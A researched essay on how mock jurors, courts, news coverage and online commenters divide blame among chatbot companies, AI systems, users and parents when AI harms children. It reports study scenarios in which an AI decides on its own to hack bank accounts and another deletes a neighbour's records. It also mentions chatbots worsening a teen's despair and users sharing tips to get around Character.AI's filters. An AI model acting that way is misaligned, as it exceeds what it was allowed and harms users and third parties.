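In two experiments from 2026, people judged specific cases, as a jury does, and put a number on each party's fault. Neither experiment included a child or a parent, but both are still useful for thinking about the 14-year-old boy and his mother. They show how people treat an AI system as a possible culprit, and how the blame they assign to a user changes when a company is also involved.

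### A bank theft

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American adults from an online panel. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants scored each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party. The scores didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame the AI heavily without blaming Brown less.

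In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and Brown's at 45. The AI also scored higher for causing the loss (80.4 against 42.2) and for foreseeing it (67.9 against 38.1). Brown's request was vague and harmless, but he still received more than half as much blame as the AI that carried out the theft.

The second study varied who chose the crime. When Brown told the AI to raise money by breaking into the bank's accounts, his blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. When he asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the AI's blame was 74 and Brown's was 50. In another version, Brown told the AI that he had political projects and wanted to fund a campaign, without asking for anything, and the AI decided by itself to go after money and influence. The scores were almost the same, at 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown.

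A score of 49 is high for someone who only talked about his plans. Some participants may have chosen a score near the middle of the scale because they were unsure. But if people do blame an adult that much for starting a conversation, a lawyer could help a company's case by pointing out that a teenager also started one.

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table shows the average blame scores from the second and third studies.

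| Instruction | Brown instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, Brown hacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Get money by hacking the bank" | Brown 87, AI 47 | AI 57, Brown 87 |
| "Get money" | Brown 50, AI 74 | AI 26, Brown 94 |

People blamed a human more than an AI for the same decision to hack a bank. The human, Brown, received a blame score of 94, and the AI received 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction.

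The swapped version is closer to the chatbot lawsuits than the original, because the AI only supplies words and a person acts on them. The AI's blame more than doubled, from 26 to 57, when it named the crime instead of just asking for money. A jury would probably make a similar distinction between a chatbot that encouraged a child to hurt himself and one that merely kept him talking. Brown's scores apply much less well to these lawsuits, since he is an adult who robs strangers, not a child who harms himself.

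### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown orders the theft. The developer's own safety tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the company released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other, Brown asks only for money, then goes grocery shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. The developer had skipped proper safety tests and says it expects users to watch the system continuously.

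| Average blame | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the theft, developer ignores its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money and goes shopping, developer skips the tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer about as much for never looking for a danger as for ignoring a known one. This would weaken a company's defense that it had no evidence of harm to teenagers, if it had none because it hadn't tested.

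Carro and Lagnado also compared these scores with those from the second study, which had no developer. In the version where Brown asks only for money, his score for causing the loss fell from 50.9 to 38.1 when the story included a developer, and his blame score fell from 49.7 to 36.4. The AI's causal score fell from 79.5 to 73.3, which could be due to chance. They conclude that adding a developer lowers the responsibility people give to the user but not to the AI.

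The evidence for that contrast is weak. The drop in blame for Brown was barely statistically significant, and it was not reliably different from the AI's drop when the two were compared directly. The stories also differed in other ways, since the later one left out Brown's political campaign and added the shopping trip. When Brown ordered the theft, the developer's presence made no difference to how much people blamed Brown.

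The fifth study suggests a simpler explanation, that people may blame a user less whenever a story contains more parties to blame. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that makes the plan and a tool that carries it out, but added no new person or company. Blame on Brown for asking for money fell even further, from 49.7 to 28.2. If extra parties also reduce blame on parents, a mother who sues the app's owner, the developer of the underlying model and a major investor may look less blameworthy than one who sues a single company.

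### Blame that an AI cannot carry

A jury must divide 100% of the fault and can't assign any of it to the AI, which can greatly affect the shares of the remaining parties. Suppose jurors scored the shopping trip as participants did, with 36 for Brown, 68 for the AI and 82 for the developer. If they scaled the scores to total 100% and added the AI's share to the developer's, Brown would carry about 19% of the fault. If they left out the AI's score before scaling, he would carry about 31%.

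Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what people do with this leftover blame. They recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree to act as mock jurors, and taught them a simplified version of the negligence test, covering lack of care, causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits, all involving a loss of $100,000.

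- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings on a forum. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man asks a friend for a diet. The friend gets one from an AI, which warns people with kidney conditions to see a doctor first, and then adds his own advice to fast. The man has a kidney condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital.
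- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to an AI, which later reproduces long passages for other users. The publisher cancels the book deal.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up his website, and it deletes his neighbor's business records from their shared server.

The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that built and ran it. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money and divided the fault once more, with a calculator on the screen showing the payout.

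Most participants didn't blame the AI at all, though 36% gave it some share of the fault in at least one of their two cases. It received some blame in 97 of the 389 usable answers. The rate was 40% for the manuscript, 37% for the deleted data, 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Participants who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind gave the AI barely more fault than others did.

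The weight-loss case looks most like one a chatbot company would want to describe to a jury, because the AI gave a clear warning and the victim ignored it. After the researchers ruled out blaming the AI, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the victim. In one group of 54 answers, 49 assigned no fault to the company. These results can't be attributed to the warning alone, because the story also makes clear that the AI's diet was safe and that the friend's fasting advice caused the injury. A chatbot that deepened a child's despair would be more like the AI that leaked the manuscript, since its own output would have caused some of the harm.

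In the first phase, three participants each gave the novelist 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. They then had to divide the AI's 15%, and they did so very differently.

| | Novelist (victim) | Company | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, with 15% on the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% |
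| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Participant A held the company responsible for everything its AI had done. Participant B raised every share of the blame proportionally. Participant C assigned the company less blame than before and more than doubled the novelist's share.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of blame ends up with the victim or the user. If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had faulted the AI (73%). If it is enough to raise every other party's share in proportion, as participant B did, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). American courts often use the proportional method when a defendant is bankrupt. The higher figure seems more relevant to chatbots, because a chatbot's replies are the company's own product, whereas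 a bankrupt defendant is an independent wrongdoer.

In those 71 answers, participants blamed the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. A child harmed after talking to a chatbot is both user and victim, so blame shifted to either would fall on the child. Jurors may be unwilling to blame a child, in which case some of the blame could go to a parent. A lawyer for the family therefore has good reason to talk about what the company designed and to avoid saying that the chatbot "decided" or "wanted" something. One participant made the family's argument without prompting, writing that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

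### Liability cliffs

The last phase of the experiment tested four of what Nguyen and colleagues call liability cliffs, each with different participants. At a liability cliff, one more percentage point of fault turns a large payment into nothing, or a small payment into a very large one. Under Florida's rule, for example, a mother with 51% of the fault recovers nothing.

Two of the four rules can bar the victim from compensation. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. Under a milder rule close to Florida's, a victim with 50% or more gets nothing. The other two rules can increase what a defendant owes. Under joint and several liability, a defendant with any fault may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well as its own. For example, if a small companion app went bankrupt, a family could collect the app's share from the developer of the underlying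 model, even if the jury had put only 5% of the fault on that developer. In a modified version, only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe the others' shares.

The researchers expected some participants to adjust their percentages to help the victim once they understood the rule, but few did. Of 258 answers from participants who had learned about a cliff, 10 crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favor. In a comparison group that hadn't learned about a cliff, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds. Across all four rules, learning about a cliff raised the share of answers on the victim's side by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6. No single rule had a reliable effect.

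Participants who did cross the threshold for an award rarely admitted why. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the award, and gave otherwise the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the story included no such promise.

The experiment probably understates how often real jurors would adjust their percentages to preserve an award. Many participants started too far from a threshold to cross it with a small change. For the 50% rule, only about 40% of answers began in the range where the researchers thought a change was likely. Participants were also judging the case of an invented man with a server problem, who inspires less sympathy than a bereaved mother in a courtroom. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, which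 found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in states where doing so would wipe out the award. States differ in other ways too, so the rule may not be the reason. If it is, a company in Florida would find it harder to get a jury to raise a mother's share from 50% to 51% than the one-point difference implies.

### If the story had a child and a parent

Brown's shopping trip is the closest parallel in either experiment to a lapse in parental supervision. He left the AI running when he was supposed to watch it, yet participants gave him less than half as much blame as the developer. This result may not apply to parents. Carro and Lagnado never compared the story with and without the trip, so it is unclear how much of his 36 points came from it. Most people would also expect a mother to be more vigilant about her son than a man about a bank's customers.

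Blame would probably depend as much on what a parent could foresee as on what she did. In the shopping version, participants rated Brown 25 and the developer 62 on foreseeing the loss, and they also blamed the developer more. If the same pattern holds for parents, a mother who had never heard of the companion app would get much less blame than one who had read the conversations and done nothing. A parent who ignored an alert about her child's distress might be judged more like the man who ignored the kidney warning. Alerts could therefore protect companies in court as well as protecting children.

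The effect of the child's age is harder to predict. Participants blamed Brown most when he chose the harmful act, and a 14-year-old who hurts himself has also, in a sense, chosen it. Most people would blame him less for that choice because he is young and in distress. Since the shares of blame have to add up to 100%, someone else must then get more, but the experiments give no good reason to expect that to be the company rather than the parent. A direct test would keep the chatbot's replies the same and vary the child's age and what the parent knew.

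### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

The case in which a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in March 2026 involved a young user and a troubled home, but not a chatbot. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., sued as a minor and was 20 when the jury reached its verdict. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and testified that she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

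The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, dated March 25, records the jurors' finding that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way, and that it failed to warn adequately. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jurors awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility for the compensatory damages to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the damages and percentages, the narrowest margin California allows.

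The companies' lawyers focused on K.G.M.'s childhood before she used either product. According to Daily Journal, they argued that her mother had abused her verbally and physically, that her father had left when she was 3, and that she feared for a sister with an eating disorder. They also alleged that she had been exposed to domestic violence, which she denied witnessing. Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day. Its lawyer also cited its parental controls and argued that users ultimately control how they use their devices.

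Most of this was an argument about causation. The companies mainly claimed that K.G.M.'s family had made her ill, not that her mother should have taken the phone away. Her lawyers could answer that claim without showing that her home was happy, because they had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

The 70/30 split covers only the two companies, not the family. The court's separate damages form, also titled *Verdict Form*, required jurors to divide 100% of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube, with no line for K.G.M., her mother, TikTok or Snap. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had earlier refused to strike the companies' argument that others shared the fault, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025), but the final form gave jurors nowhere to record such a finding, so the split doesn't show how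 much any juror blamed the mother. The verdict is good evidence that a jury will hold companies liable despite serious allegations about a child's home, but it doesn't measure how much a jury would reduce an award because of those allegations.

Jurors also had reasons that a short written story could not supply. Two of them told reporters that the testimony of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "didn't sit well with us", and that he had seemed to change parts of it. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes another juror who wanted the companies "to feel it". The jury had spent almost eight weeks on the trial, whereas the mock jurors read a paragraph about each case.

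Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on June 9 and rejected their argument that Section 230 protected them. The verdict may not last, because Google said it plans to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

Even if the verdict stands, a bereaved parent suing a chatbot company could face a harder trial than K.G.M. did. K.G.M. was the plaintiff, so evidence that her mother had mistreated her may have made jurors more sympathetic to her. When a mother sues over her child's death, evidence that she mistreated the child counts against her. Hans, whose book on civil juries Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued.

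Because of Section 230, the jurors in Los Angeles were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. saw and consider only features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. Section 230 is a poor fit for a chatbot's own replies, so a jury in a chatbot case is much more likely to read them and hold the company responsible for their content.

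## How news reports and online discussions assign blame

Most people with an opinion about these cases know them from news stories, which often include excerpts from the chats, and perhaps from some of the comments below. The stories usually present the chatbot as the main cause of the harm, while commenters seem much more willing to blame the parents.

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases of suicide, psychosis or another mental health crisis linked to a chatbot. They searched Google News in English and French and kept articles from recognized outlets that described a specific case. The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles appeared between September 16, 2025, and January 19, 2026. About two-thirds came from American outlets, and 51 were about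 ChatGPT.

Two coders recorded the main cause of the harm according to each article. The results cover 61 articles.

| Main cause according to the article | Articles |
|---|---|
| Behavior of the AI system | 45 |
| Company or design choices | 8 |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 |
| Regulatory or platform failure | 2 |

The top two rows make up 87% of the coded articles, but they don't mean the same thing. A reader who learns that a chatbot encouraged a boy's despair still has to decide who is responsible. One reader might conclude that the company should have built a safer product, and another that the boy should never have been using it. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who blamed an AI disagreed widely about who should take over its share of the blame.

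Most reporters were careful in how they described causation, by Chung and colleagues' measure, though the researchers had expected many articles to use causal language stronger than the evidence allowed. The main causal term was "alleged" in 33 of the 61 articles, "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in only five. The headlines were less restrained, and the coders classed just over half of them as alarmist or as moral panic.

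Only four of the 71 articles explicitly offered an alternative explanation for what happened. Twelve reported a history of mental illness, and many mentioned other stresses, usually in broad terms, but reporters seem to have treated these facts as background rather than as competing explanations. Readers may then see an earlier diagnosis as a vulnerability that the company should have allowed for, whereas a defense lawyer would present it as the real cause of the death.

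### Whether news coverage leaves parents out

None of the four categories is for parents. Perhaps no article presented them as the main cause, or perhaps the coding scheme had no category for them and any such article ended up under "mixed or unclear". The counts can't separate these possibilities, but even if all six mixed or unclear articles mainly blamed parents, that would be a tenth of the total.

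Articles may criticize parents more often than that without treating them as the main cause. The coders recorded one main cause per article, so a story that quoted a psychologist on poor supervision at home could still count under AI behavior. Only 21 of the 71 articles were about minors, and 35 were about adults aged 18 to 64, whom few people would expect parents to supervise. The evidence on how the press treats parents of harmed children therefore rests on about 20 articles, 19 of them about a death. Reporters have reason not to criticize a bereaved parent, especially one who is their source. Parents' absence from the results probably reflects the coverage at least in part, but the review can't show how much.

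Parents also appear in these stories in other roles, as plaintiffs, witnesses and people to warn. In ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, Sewell Setzer's mother wants other parents to know the dangers and the companies to be held accountable. Common Sense Media responded to her lawsuit by condemning Character.AI's "negligent practices" and calling the case "a wake-up call for parents". Both messages give parents a role in preventing future harm without blaming them for what has already happened. Parental controls, among the safeguards articles mentioned most often, do the same.

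Video reports can also lead viewers to think about the technology before the family. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* examines public reactions to a report that opens with a retired professor who calls her AI companion her husband. The report then introduces the creator of a companion app and an academic who wants urgent regulation before turning to the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. By then, viewers can already attribute the death to the dangers of AI companions. They would ask different questions if the report began with the boy's school and home.

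### How lawsuits and chat logs shape the story

At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit. Of the 61 coded articles, 34 used chat logs or screenshots as their main evidence, eight used family testimony, seven used a legal complaint, and only one used police or medical records.

A complaint is a convenient basis for a news story because, as Chung and colleagues point out, it gives a reporter an ordered narrative, identifiable parties and documents to quote. American law also generally protects reporters who fairly and accurately describe a court filing, even if the accusations turn out to be false. But a complaint is one side's case. It names companies as defendants, and a lawyer who represents a mother has little reason to describe lapses at home, except to answer criticism in advance.

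Chat logs have a different bias. They preserve the chatbot's exact words, but there is no transcript of what happened at home or at school. Families often supply the logs, and they or their lawyers can choose which passages to release. Readers then see a few alarming exchanges together, though these may have been spread over months and thousands of messages. This makes the company's failure to react look worse, and can make a parent look careless for missing signs that were much harder to see at the time.

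The companies rarely argue back in these articles. Among the 60 articles with a coded company response, 27 reported new safety measures, 17 no comment, nine a change of policy and only four a denial or dispute. Many readers will take a new safety feature as a partial admission of fault, although American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use it that way. A company that publicly blamed a grieving mother would risk a backlash for little benefit, and it can still make that argument at trial, as Meta's and YouTube's lawyers did when they described K.G.M.'s troubled childhood to the jury in Los Angeles. Criticism of a family may therefore reach the public long after the first stories about the lawsuit.

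Lawyers also affect which cases become news. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) profiles Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first wrongful death cases against generative AI companies. Hundreds of people have contacted her to blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency, while Chung and colleagues found 36 cases in four months of news coverage. Even if many of those hundreds have weak claims, the press covers only a small selection. Parents who mainly blame themselves, or who never found the chats, are unlikely to call a lawyer. Coverage based on lawsuits will miss most of these families, including some that the parental-responsibility framing might fit best.

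Some commentary is more skeptical. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* compares the Setzer case to earlier panics over technology, in which grief and fear distorted the evidence.

### Which harms get reported

Suicide dominates the articles in the review partly because Chung and colleagues included "suicide" and "self harm" in their search terms. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered a broader set of 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI of any kind harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most came from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries.

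The most common harm to individual children was sexualization, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131, addiction or compulsive use with 79, and self-harm with 69. The self-harm figure leaves out at least some suicides, because the researchers coded Setzer's death as a loss of life in a separate category of physical harms. Even if all 85 incidents in that category were suicides, the combined total would be less than half the number for sexualization.

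Many children sexualized in AI-generated images never used the product that made them, which affects who can be blamed. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app in 2023 to make fake nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls' parents could not have prevented this by supervising their daughters. The parents of the students who made the images might have prevented it, and so might the company that let anyone upload a photograph of a child. Chatbot cases are unusual because the harmed child is normally also the user, so people quickly think of that child's parents.

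Jiao and colleagues warn that public reporting favors "acute, legally actionable, and media-legible events" over harms that build up slowly in private. Reporters can cover a death or a fake image, but they have no event to describe when a girl gradually stops confiding in her friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to. The ranking therefore reflects what gets reported, and dependence on chatbots could be much more common than its position suggests.

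The analysis also gives parents little part in the failures. It assigns the power to intervene to developers, organizations that deploy AI, and platforms. One recommended fix for companion chatbots is "guardian visibility", which would let a parent see more of what is happening. The coding scheme classifies failures in the design, development, release and use of AI systems, so it has no obvious category for a lapse in supervision at home. Research that starts from AI incidents will tend to find AI failures, just as a study of household accidents would probably find more lapses by parents.

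### What parents and teenagers see

Parents would have little help in noticing the harms that rarely make the news. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared what parents and teenagers write about young people's use of AI companions. The researchers began with more than three million Reddit posts from two teenage and six parenting communities, written between January 2023 and July 2026. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed these to 1,628 relevant posts, 1,489 from the teenage communities and 139 from the parenting ones. The model then labeled each post by topic, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against their own.

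| Share of posts that mention | Teenagers | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| A companion app by name | 49% | 24% |

Berkane and colleagues explain these differences by what parents can notice. A child who talks to a character for hours every night is awake when he should be asleep, which parents can see without reading the chat, and they raise dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages stand out even to a parent who only skims the chat. But a teenager who tells a chatbot about a fight with a friend shows no outward sign of it, and the exchange looks ordinary to anyone who reads it. Parents therefore often miss emotional support,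 the use that teenagers describe most.

How parents say they supervise fits this explanation. In 39% of their posts they described restrictions, such as deleting an app or allowing 15 minutes of ChatGPT a day. In 37% they described monitoring, mostly by reading chat logs, and in 32% they described talking to the child about rules or risks. Only four posts described a parent using the chatbot with the child, and these involved young children. A teenager is unlikely to confide in a chatbot while a parent watches, so parents who used it with their teenager probably wouldn't see much emotional support either.

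Another explanation is that parents post when something has gone wrong. A mother who finds sexual messages on her son's phone may ask strangers for advice, while one who learns that he asked ChatGPT about a quarrel may see no reason to. If so, parents know more about children seeking emotional support from chatbots than their posts suggest. The parents were also writing about children of all ages, and there were only 139 posts, so the gap between 19% and 16% on dependence means little. The difference between 47% and 6% on sexual content is much too large to be chance, though the tendency to post about problems probably inflates it.

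Even so, parents seem to discuss companion apps rarely. Only about one in 2,800 usable posts in the parenting communities was about a young person's use of AI companions, compared with one in 780 in the teenage communities. Many people on parenting forums have babies or toddlers, which would explain part of the gap.

### Whether parents can supervise these conversations

Blaming parents assumes that a reasonably attentive parent could have prevented the harm. That parent would have to know about the app, see how the child uses it, recognize the danger and respond in a way that helps. The posts in Berkane and colleagues' study contain evidence on each of these steps, although the study wasn't about blame.

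Many parents appear to learn about a companion app only after a problem. They rarely named specific companion apps in their posts. PolyBuzz was the only one they named more often than teenagers did, usually when describing how they discovered that their child used it. One parent found a companion app while searching a child's phone after a self-harm incident. Others weren't sure whether their child was talking to a chatbot or a person. Even parents who know about the app may not be able to read the chats, and one wrote that their daughter was deleting hers.

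Danger is easier to recognize when it appears in a single message. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents treated single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirtation, as high risk, while child development experts looked for patterns over time. A parent who reads the chat log from the right day might see an explicit cry for help. A slow withdrawal from friends and family is harder to detect in any one conversation, though a parent may notice it at home.

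Taking the chatbot away can also be harmful. Some teenagers wrote that they had nobody else to talk to, and one asked during an outage how to hold back suicidal thoughts without it. This is a serious argument against letting a child become so dependent on a chatbot, but also a reason for parents not to delete the app overnight and assume the danger has passed. Berkane and colleagues recommend that parents ask their children what they get from a chatbot before deciding whether to remove it.

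*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that teenagers rarely disclose their chatbot use at home and that parents overestimate the safeguards. The study itself covers 318 posts about overreliance on Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started by looking for support or creative play and then became strongly attached, and some lost sleep or fell behind at school. Their common reasons for cutting back were recognizing the harm themselves, returning to offline life and running into new restrictions on the platform. A parent stepping in was not among the common reasons, though teenagers whose parents had stopped them early may have had less cause to post.

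Based on these findings, the mother of the 14-year-old boy described at the start was responsible mainly for missing his late nights. She could have noticed that he was awake and asked what he was doing. If she had read the chats, she would have noticed the jealous girlfriend and his statement that he felt hopeless, but she didn't know the app existed. It seems fairer to blame her for not checking on him at night for four months than for failing to respond to chats she had never seen.

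The findings are no excuse for the company either. Content filters and age checks can keep sexual material away from children, but Berkane and colleagues note that these measures do nothing about emotional reliance. Software that checks one message at a time will probably miss it too, even though the company has the full record of conversations.

### How chatbot users divide the blame

People who use companion apps have their own views on who is at fault when a chatbot behaves badly. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,078 Reddit posts from Character.AI user communities and the written descriptions of 2,468 characters. The posts come from users of any age, and the complaints are mostly about unpleasant or unexpected replies rather than injuries.

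The users disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the platform's developers. Others blamed the character's creator, and one user attributed bad experiences to creators who don't know how to use the site. A few creators accepted this and took their characters offline to rework them, while others added a disclaimer that they couldn't fully control what the character might say. Some users blamed the person in the conversation, asking what he had done to make the chatbot act that way. Others suspected that chatbots learned bad behavior from strangers' chats.

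Users probably blame creators more than they deserve, since Lee and Joseph found that most creators write little. Kieserman and colleagues similarly point out that Character.AI's own system generates the content that carries the risk, whereas fan fiction sites host stories that people have written.

Blame seems more concentrated when no other user wrote the character. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined user feedback about Replika, where each person has their own companion. Many users explicitly blamed its maker, Luka Inc., for the chatbot's sexual behavior. A company that lets users write characters may therefore attract less public blame.

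Character.AI users also faulted the company for its safeguards. They complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much, and some shared tips for getting around the filters. When adults and teenagers use the same app, a change that protects a 14-year-old can make the app seem broken to an adult. The company therefore has a commercial reason to add safeguards slowly, and users who dislike restrictions have a reason to say that protecting children is the parents' job.

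*Who is Responsible for Teens' AI Companion Overreliance?* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) analyzed replies in the main Character.AI community on Reddit to users aged 13 to 17 who had written about relying on the app too much. When commenters discussed responsibility, they often assigned it to parents and platform companies rather than to the teenagers. Commenters described parents as gatekeepers and criticized the company for design choices that exposed minors to risk. They also argued over whether restrictions would take away teenagers' autonomy and the benefits of the chatbots.

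In *You Need to Drop the App* (2026), Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues examined 973 comment threads under 144 posts by teenagers asking for help, and found mostly advice and emotional support, with some mockery. Commenters raised both parental responsibility and product liability. They were probably gentler with the teenagers because they were replying to a young person who had just asked for help. Commenters on a news story about a death are talking about strangers, and can be much harsher.

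### Comment threads on the Setzer case

Three public threads about Sewell Setzer's death illustrate the arguments that recur, but they are not a representative sample of public opinion. The longest, with 94 comments, is on the technology news site Slashdot, under *Teen Dies After Intense Bond with Character.AI Chatbot* (2024). The other two are on the smaller discussion sites Lemmy and Tildes.

Many of the Slashdot commenters argued that his parents should have noticed. One wrote that if a child could become suicidally attached to a chatbot without his parents seeing it coming, "you weren't parenting". The same commenter accepted that the death might not have been preventable. Others replied that teenagers can hide depression well and are often moody and distant anyway. One parent described searching a child's phone, finding messages about suicide exchanged with another child hundreds of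 kilometers away, and calling the police to check on the other child. Supervision worked in that case because the messages were explicit and the parent happened to look.

Commenters repeatedly raised screen time and isolation. Some said that parents should get a withdrawn teenager into clubs or sports, and one wanted adults to supervise all of a teenager's communication. Another replied that most parents would find this extreme and that a determined 14-year-old would get around it. In the Lemmy thread *Sewell Setzer was a happy child*, a commenter said parents were responsible for getting their children mental health support and criticized how easily American children can reach their parents' guns. Safe gun storage is a separate duty from monitoring a child's phone. Parents can fulfill it without knowing anything about chatbots, and it protects a child whatever the cause of the despair.

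Some of the accusations conflict with published facts. One Slashdot commenter said the mother was responsible for getting her son into treatment. But according to a news passage quoted in the Tildes thread *character ai faces us lawsuit after teens suicide*, his parents had arranged a therapist after he got into trouble at school, and he went to five sessions. Another Slashdot commenter argued that the parents had failed because Apple's App Store rated the app 17+. According to Slashdot's *Another Lawsuit Blames an AI Company of Complicity In a Teenager's Suicide*, however, the store rated it 12+ during the months in 2023 when another teenager, Juliana Peralta, was using it, so she didn't need a parent's approval.

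Commenters also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. The complaint alleged that in his last days Setzer tried to reach the chatbot through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. One commenter cited this as a sign of negligence and didn't believe his mother was unaware of how hard he was trying. It could equally suggest that taking away a phone doesn't work when a child badly wants to return to an app and there are other devices in the house.

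The commenters who faulted the company said that it built the chatbot to keep people engaged, with little concern for young people's mental health. One asked why Character.AI accepted 14-year-olds if a good parent would never let a 14-year-old use it. This is a strong reply to those who blame parents, because the more obvious the danger is supposed to be to a parent, the harder it is for the company to say that it could not have foreseen it. Others defended the product, saying that it might help lonely people or comparing it to peanuts, which kill a few people but remain on sale.

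Several commenters attacked the mother's motives for suing. The first comment in the Slashdot thread accused her of diverting her guilt and trying to get rich. Others replied that a family deserves compensation if a commercial product contributed to their child's death. A wish for money has no bearing on whether the chatbot was dangerous or whether she supervised her son, but a juror who shares this suspicion might judge her less favorably on both questions.

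### Who blames parents more

Of the 14 comments that opened a new branch of the Slashdot thread, five faulted the parents or questioned what they had done. None of the 14 argued directly that Character.AI was liable, and most of the arguments against the company came in replies. The news review had four categories of main cause, none of them for parents. The two sources differ sharply, but their figures aren't equivalent because the news coders counted only the main cause, while the count of comments includes any criticism. The thread also dates from October 2024, almost a year before the first article in the review, and readers of a technology site may be unusually skeptical of claims against software.

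Comment threads are still likely to be harder on parents than news reports are. Commenters have usually just read a story in which a family accuses a company. Those who agree with the family have little to add, while those who disagree can easily criticize the parents. Pseudonymous commenters also risk little by blaming a bereaved mother, whereas a reporter could lose a source and a company could lose customers.

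News coverage and online comments are unreliable guides to what most people think. In the Canadian survey, 12% of respondents held parents primarily responsible when a chatbot harms a young person. That share is higher than the news review would suggest and much lower than the opening comments on Slashdot would suggest.

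## Dangerous advice from a voice assistant and an AI toy

Amazon's Alexa and a talking teddy bear called Kumma both gave advice that could have injured a child, though no injuries were reported. People therefore argued about whether the products were acceptable and whether parents should have let children use them.

### Alexa and the coin

On December 26, 2021, Kristin Livdahl and her 10-year-old daughter were at home in Minnesota in bad weather. They had been copying physical challenges from a gym teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over with a shoe balanced on one foot. The girl wanted another, so she asked the family's Echo, a smart speaker that runs Alexa, for "a challenge to do". Alexa answered with a stunt it had found on the web, which involves touching a coin to a partly inserted electrical plug.

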